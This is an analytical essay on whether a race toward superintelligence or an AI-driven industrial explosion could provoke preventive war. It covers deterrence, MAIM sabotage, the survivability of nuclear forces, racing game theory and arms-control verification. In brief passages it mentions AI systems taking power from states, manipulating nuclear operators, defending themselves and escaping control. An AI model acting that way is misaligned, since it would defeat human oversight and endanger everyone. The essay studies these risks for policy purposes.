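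The leader's effort to stop rivals from copying its technology might alarm them more than its growth does. As long as a laggard can copy, it has good reason to wait rather than attack, and it may not be a declining state at all. If the leader stops the copying, waiting looks worse. One reader, commenting on the forum copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, argues that copying could stop anyway, since few people would know the secrets once AI did the research. The reader thinks even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else unless they attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

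### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

Nuclear deterrence is the strongest reason to doubt that a huge production lead would result in war. A country with a second-strike capability can still refuse a rival's demands, even when the rival makes 16 times as many drones.

An industrial explosion could weaken this protection by making missile defences plentiful. Suppose 50 of the laggard's warheads survive an attack, and each interceptor has an even chance of stopping one. With 100 interceptors, the leader can fire two at each warhead, and about 12 get through. With 400, it can fire eight at each, and most likely none get through. In practice, decoys could fool many interceptors at once, and the laggard could use weapons that fly low or arrive by sea. But a large production lead in interceptors might still protect the leader from retaliation, which more warheads could not do. Large numbers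 of underwater drones might also make submarines easier to find.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a state with a truly effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation. A leading power that expected others to get such a defence might feel pressure to strike before it lost its advantage. They also warn that a much larger industrial base could build much larger nuclear arsenals. They think today's arsenals are unlikely to cause a nuclear winter, though some climate scientists disagree, but that the risk would be much higher if arsenals grew by orders of magnitude.

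### Whether the laggard would attack

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger consider an AI that tries to take power from nation states, rather than a conflict between two rival states. They suggest that "a smaller power differential could mean a more violent conflict." A vastly stronger AI might disarm the states with little fighting, but states with advanced weapons and AI of their own could resist.

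The idea is also plausible for two states, but it concerns how violent a war would be, not how likely it is. A laggard facing odds of 16 to 1 may give in without a fight, while two nearly equal states can both hope to win. The war in Ukraine, where the lead in drones has changed hands, has been long and bloody. The Pacific war was also long and bloody, despite America's huge industrial lead, because Japan attacked while the fleets were still close in size. A war over an industrial explosion could follow the same pattern if the laggard attacked before the leader's factories had filled its arsenal, since the two sides would be fairly well matched at first.

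In the bargaining model, the speed of the leader's growth can determine whether the two sides reach a peaceful settlement. In the example with 1,000 weapons each, the laggard's chance of winning under Fearon's formula (with n = 1) falls by about 5 percentage points in the second year if the leader's output doubles every 12 months, and by about 30 points if it doubles every three months. In Powell's model, if war would destroy a tenth of what the two sides are disputing, they can reach a settlement when the chance falls by 5 points in a year, but not when it falls by 30.

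In this example, faster growth makes the yearly drop nearly six times as large, but it cuts the time before the leader has three times as many weapons only to a third, from four years to 16 months. The laggard could still prepare an attack in that time. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about three months after its conditional decision in September 1941 to go to war. The laggard would have much less time if the leader hid its progress or converted its factories quickly.

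However, fast growth also makes a limited attack less useful. If the leader's industry doubles every year, destroying half of it sets the leader back by one year, but if it doubles every three months, the same attack gains the laggard only three months. Even destroying 90 per cent would gain only ten months at that speed. Levy's doubt about striking a target that can soon rebuild is especially relevant here. The laggard would have to keep attacking, destroy nearly everything or occupy the country, and nuclear retaliation could make any of these suicidal. The laggard might do better to strike the AI project before the factories exist.

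On balance, a self-expanding robot industry would strengthen the lagging country's motive to attack more than it would shorten the time available for an attack. This would make war more likely only if the lagging country could neither copy the technology nor rely on its nuclear weapons. If it could do either, it would have good reason to build its own robots instead of attacking.

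## Whether a state would attack to stop a rival reaching superintelligence

A lagging country would gain more from attacking a rival's AI project than from bombing factories that can replace themselves within months. Most writing on war and superintelligence is about attacks on AI projects. Such an attack would hit data centres, chip plants or researchers when the rival had attacked nobody and might not yet have built any new weapons.

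The motive for an attack would be fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states whatever they do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a route to one in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series Situational Awareness. Robot factories would multiply until the leader had billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors, which he thinks would require no godlike inventions. But he allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to dwarf the others, so rivals would have years to notice and either copy the leader or try to stop it.

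### The case that a rival would attack

The best-known version of this idea comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They predict that if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

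Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would have a reason to sabotage a state's superintelligence project whether it expected the project to succeed or fail. Success could leave the rival at that state's mercy, and failure could release a system that nobody controls. They also think sabotage is relatively easy. If every government knows this, none will start such a project, and no sabotage will be needed.

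Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is an imperfect parallel to mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after an attack. If MAIM failed to deter a rival, a government carrying out the threat would have to launch a preventive attack on a country that had not attacked anyone, and strike again whenever the rival's AI project recovered.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, on the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, China might attack before the Americans finished. These people assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments care about survival and understand what is at stake. An advantage over China or Russia could be decisive only if it cancelled their nuclear deterrents, so a Chinese government that cared about survival would see the American project as a threat to its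 existence. Katzke and Futerman do not claim that these assumptions are true. They object to using them to justify a race but ignoring them when predicting China's reaction.

They see three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to either. The United States might hide its project, but China would probably notice the construction, the energy use and the movements of researchers. Or China might believe it had a good chance of winning, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

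Katzke and Futerman accept that full nuclear retaliation would threaten China about as much as American superintelligence would. They therefore consider a limited attack, using cyberweapons, conventional missiles or perhaps tactical nuclear weapons. Suppose Chinese leaders thought American domination half as bad as nuclear war, and believed the American project had a 20 per cent chance of leading to domination. A strike that was sure to end the project would then be worthwhile if it had less than a 10 per cent chance of escalating to nuclear war. If the strike had only a 50 per cent chance of success, the limit would be about 5 per cent.

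A state also needs time to notice the danger before it can attack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Oscar Delaney argues that China would probably have time to respond if AI took months or years to reach superintelligence. He thinks a sudden breakthrough could catch China unawares but would be surprising, since progress has been fairly steady. He also doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, because even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival intervened.

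*AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) distinguishes two dangers. In the first, no peaceful arrangement would suit everyone, for example because one state will soon outmatch all others and cannot credibly promise not to disempower them. This is an extreme form of Fearon's commitment problem. In the second, a workable arrangement exists, but leaders fail to reach it because they misread the situation or the arrangement is too unfamiliar for them to trust in time. The second danger seems at least as likely, and better communication could reduce it.

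Some evidence comes from games. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that teams playing governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, in which participants who saw an advantage in being first recommended more aggressive responses. But people in such games have agreed to imagine that AI will transform the world, so the games suggest what leaders might do if they believed this, not whether they would believe it.

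### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, offer the most systematic framework. In this working paper for RAND, they ask how governments would behave if rapid progress towards AGI continued. They apply a set of variables to three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, lists the four main variables:

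1. the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
2. how well the available ways of preventing it would work
3. how much they would cost
4. whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway

The risk of an attack is higher if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and higher still if they expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

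For the United States and China, most of these variables currently favour peace. Neither government acts as if it expects a permanent shift in power within months, an attack might not work, and it could lead to nuclear war. The belief that conflict is inevitable is harder to judge. It would spread quickly in a crisis over Taiwan, and it would make a state more willing to attack even if nothing about AI had changed.

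Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, extends this to preventive attacks in general. The attacker is therefore more likely to be the leader, which makes sense because a state that already has AGI knows how valuable it is and may have better weapons than its target. A state that was behind would have to attack a stronger country over a technology that neither side had yet seen working.

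The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had atomic bombs, though preventive war attracted more open support after that monopoly ended. At least one American analyst has suggested that the United States should consider striking Chinese data centres if China came close to reaching AGI first.

If war depends on what leaders believe, warning them about AI could be dangerous. Import AI describes this as a trap for people who work on AI policy, who must either inform governments about very powerful AI or hope that leaving them uninformed prevents war. But ignorance is a poor safeguard, because a government that had ignored AI for years might suddenly change its mind after a rival's breakthrough, when it had little time to consider anything except an attack.

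### Submarines, mobile missiles and missile defence

Fearon doubts that AI could give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear power (*One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need to destroy all of its rival's weapons at once or stop nearly all of those that survived. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

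Submarines are the usual example of a weapon that AI might expose, by combining data from many underwater sensors. Even if AI could find them, the attacker would have to sink every one at about the same time. If the laggard has six missile submarines and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each, there is still a 26 per cent chance that at least one survives, perhaps with a dozen missiles. The laggard can also deploy its submarines differently. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of an enemy's submarine-hunting forces.

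Mobile launchers on land are easier to spot but more numerous. With a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, an attacker would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Raising that to 90 per cent would require a 99.9 per cent chance against each launcher. Decoys would multiply the targets. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much sensor data may be an intractable computing problem, even for a superintelligence.

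These figures come from treating the strike on each submarine or launcher as independent of the others. A breakthrough in tracking could expose most of them at once, which would make total success more likely than the figures suggest. But a single hidden fault could also make the whole attack fail. Fearon stresses that thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, and that nobody could rehearse them in real conditions. An AI might estimate the odds, but its government could not check the estimate before launching an attack that put its own cities at risk of retaliation.

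Fearon thinks missile defence is harder still. The laggard could fire manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, put weapons into partial orbits or add decoys. If a shield stopped all missiles, the laggard could use other means of delivery, such as unmanned submarines near ports or small bombs smuggled into cities. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

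A state could also launch a cyberattack on a rival's command system, but Fearon expects the effects to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also disconnect these systems more thoroughly from outside networks. An AI that could manipulate the people who run these systems would be harder to guard against, though Fearon remarks that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in a world with such an AI.

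Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons protect a weak state. The country has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy but is fairly secure against invasion. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker.

Fearon's argument about conventional weapons is less reassuring for Taiwan, because better AI targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack, and the United States would need time to adapt. By contrast, Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would face most of the difficulties that make decisive victories rare in modern war, since the enemy keeps adapting.

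Fearon makes a good case that the laggard could restore its deterrent, but some of his remedies would take years, and some would be frightening. A government that found a foreign nuclear bomb hidden in one of its cities might not consider that it was meant as a deterrent. Fearon admits that trying to restore deterrence could create new dangers. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about a crisis in which two frightened governments each suspect the other might strike first.

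Fearon also doubts that it is useful to define superintelligence when people cannot yet conceive of it, and prefers to ask what it could not do. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't show how AI would find every submarine. The present limits matter more to a decision about war, because the lagging state's leaders would have to weigh a speculative loss of their deterrent against a real risk of retaliation.

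### Whether a strike would work

Attacking an AI project could fail even if the attacker escaped nuclear retaliation. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) examined MAIM for RAND, and one of the three summarises their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence on the rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

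The count of hundreds may be too high if the aim is only delay. Training the largest models requires huge data centres, which cannot be moved, and losing a few might set a project back by many months. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so at least one government already regards such sites as targets. But those sites were in small countries within easy range, whereas bombing data centres in mainland China or the United States would mean attacking the home territory of a nuclear power.

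A model is much easier to move than the buildings that house it. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about a terabyte at one byte each. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it to another site in under 15 minutes. Bombing could therefore reduce the computing power available to a finished model without destroying the model. Secret research is also hard to hit, and if the breakthrough came from a better algorithm, the attacker might not know which building to target.

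The lack of a clear threshold for attacking may be the most serious problem for MAIM. Israel could bomb an Iraqi reactor before it started working, but AI models improve in small steps, so there is no comparable moment to attack. The state that is behind risks war over a project that might have failed if it attacks early, and may be too late if it waits for clear evidence. A defender of MAIM could answer that vague threats sometimes deter too, as they did over Berlin. But the rival would still have to recognise which step was dangerous, and even its own engineers might not know.

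Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders will get as far as deciding whether to attack, because superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility and politicians are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Lawfare reports that many leaders expect AGI to be militarily decisive, but it quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and does not command a military. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an ostensibly harmless activity. They make an exception for a rival whose AI systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, in which each system helps to build a better one and progress keeps accelerating.

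Disbelief in superintelligence could disappear in a week if a new system did something astonishing, but a rival's project would still be difficult to destroy, and might become more so if the system helped defend itself against hackers.

Espionage gives a state that is behind another reason to wait. If China could steal the trained parameters of an American model, it could close much of the gap at little expense, whereas an attack would destroy the research it hoped to copy. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach superintelligence first. They could spy on the research, follow quickly and hope to put the technology to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private American company.

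Katzke and Futerman conclude that although poor security lets rivals keep up, good security could make them desperate enough to attack. Extreme security would also probably concentrate the project in fewer places, making it easier to bomb. The level of security that is best for peace may therefore be lower than the level that is best for winning the race, though nobody could say what that level is.

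### What a laggard can do short of war

Covert sabotage is the obvious first step. An intelligence service could corrupt training data, damage cooling systems or plant faults in software. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. A similar attack on an AI project might gain the state that is behind some months, and the victim might blame an engineering mistake.

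Secrecy reduces the danger of retaliation, but it also prevents sabotage from deterring anyone. A government that does not know why its training run failed will try again. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could also enter a crisis unaware that an enemy had compromised its systems, and so overestimate how well it would do in a war. Even so, Root finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome of several simple game models. Conditions for cooperation can appear when Root adds the dangers that AGI could pose to everyone.

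Stealing the leader's model may be more useful to the laggard than sabotage. Theft brings the laggard closer to the leader instead of slowing them both, and it gives neither side an obvious reason to bomb the other. However, a state with fewer chips would get less work out of the same model, and it would not learn the laboratory's next idea unless its spies stayed in place.

A third option is to rush. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models a race in which states can gain speed by giving up safety, so falling behind can tempt a state to gamble on a system it does not fully trust. In an example with invented numbers, a state that is behind values winning at 10, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −10. If it works carefully, it has a 10 per cent chance of winning, which gives an expected value of 1. If it cuts corners, it has a 40 per cent chance of deploying its system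 first, but 30 per cent of those deployments end in catastrophe. The expected value is then 0.4 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10), or 1.6, so the state chooses to cut corners.

If the laggard expected the leader to treat it decently, so that losing was worth 4 instead of 0, careful work would be worth 4.6 and the gamble only 4. The leader can therefore influence how recklessly its rival behaves. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of the same temptation, saying that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. An unsafe system could harm everyone, including the leader.

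A state that is behind could also let machines make more of its nuclear launch decisions, so that its weapons would fire even if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think this might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite "dead hand", a Soviet system for semi-automatic launch, as a precedent. It might restore some deterrence without attacking anyone, but with a greater danger from false alarms.

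The state that is behind can also bargain while it still has something to offer. It could accept limits on its own project in exchange for a share of the benefits, or threaten to withhold minerals and chips. Bargaining would work best early, before the leader is strong enough to ignore an agreement, because the leader cannot bind itself to keep its promises later (the commitment problem).

### Ways to lower the risk

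Mueller sorts ways to prevent an attack into protecting the target, threatening retaliation and offering reassurance. Protection works whatever the attacker intends, but the defender must pay for it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is left exposed. It also deters poorly when an attack is cheap, since a hacker with a 1 per cent chance of success and nothing to lose may as well try. Threats of retaliation cost less but require the victim to know who attacked it.

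*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States rely mainly on protection, by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. It may be most useful for a state that is behind, which has less reason to attack to prevent a rival's breakthrough if it can survive one.

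*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint and assurance as well as resilience. The leading state could, for example, avoid talk of permanent dominance and keep its AI systems away from a rival's nuclear forces, which would ease fears about how it meant to use its advantage. Rivals could see some of this restraint, but they would still be relying on the goodwill of a government that could change its policy or lose an election. American advocates of racing make reassurance harder when they promise, as Amodei did in 2024, to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

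The table compares the main proposals by the link in the argument that each tries to break.

| Proposal | What it tries to change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of sabotage | the leader's hope of finishing the project | no clear threshold, and carrying it out could start a war |
| Rideout | how much a breakthrough or an attack would hurt | high costs in advance, with gaps left over |
| Restraint and assurance | fear of what the leader will do | the leader can change its mind |
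| Verified limits | the chance that either side builds superintelligence | inspectors need access to secrets |
| Better protected nuclear forces | the belief that AI can cancel deterrence | may set off a nuclear arms race |

Verified limits would deal with the cause of the fear most directly. Katzke and Futerman call the choice a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if the other also holds back. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the other gets 0. (Their printed table gives these results only if the second player's payoff comes first.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same.

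The result depends on the low payoff from racing alone. If that payoff were 12, each state would race even if it knew the other would not, which is a prisoner's dilemma. In RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the outcome depends on how governments weigh the advantage of being first against dangers such as war and loss of control. The two models differ mostly in the value they assign to winning, which nobody can measure yet.

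Katzke and Futerman also give a case in which a government that cares only about its own survival would race. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it races. It would hold back if inspections cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent, or if it believed that racing had more than about an 11 per cent chance of starting an equally disastrous war.

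Researchers disagree about whether inspections could work. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors would have to look into each state's military and economic secrets. Both views could be partly right, because a training run that uses a large share of a country's chips should be hard to disguise, but learning what a finished model is for would be much harder.

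Miles Brundage, in the same collection, suggests accounting for as much computing power as possible. Better algorithms could eventually make even a small unaccounted-for amount dangerous, because they would let a state do more with fewer chips. Brundage would enforce the rules with trade penalties, remote shutdown of chips and, in extreme cases, the threat of military action. The military threat resembles MAIM but has the advantage that states would have agreed in advance on what counted as a violation.

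Sarah Kreps instead proposes a faster and more open race, because she thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how capable a rival's AI is. Openness would help prevent a war caused by misjudgement. But speed makes a shift in power harder to bargain over, and a state that could see how fast it was falling behind might become more willing to attack.

Rendall and colleagues suggest the more modest step of sharing research on keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Likewise, neither the United States nor China would gain if the other lost control of a superintelligence. Shared research would remove one reason for attacking a rival's project, though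 the state that was behind might be just as afraid of a superintelligence that fully obeyed its rival's government.
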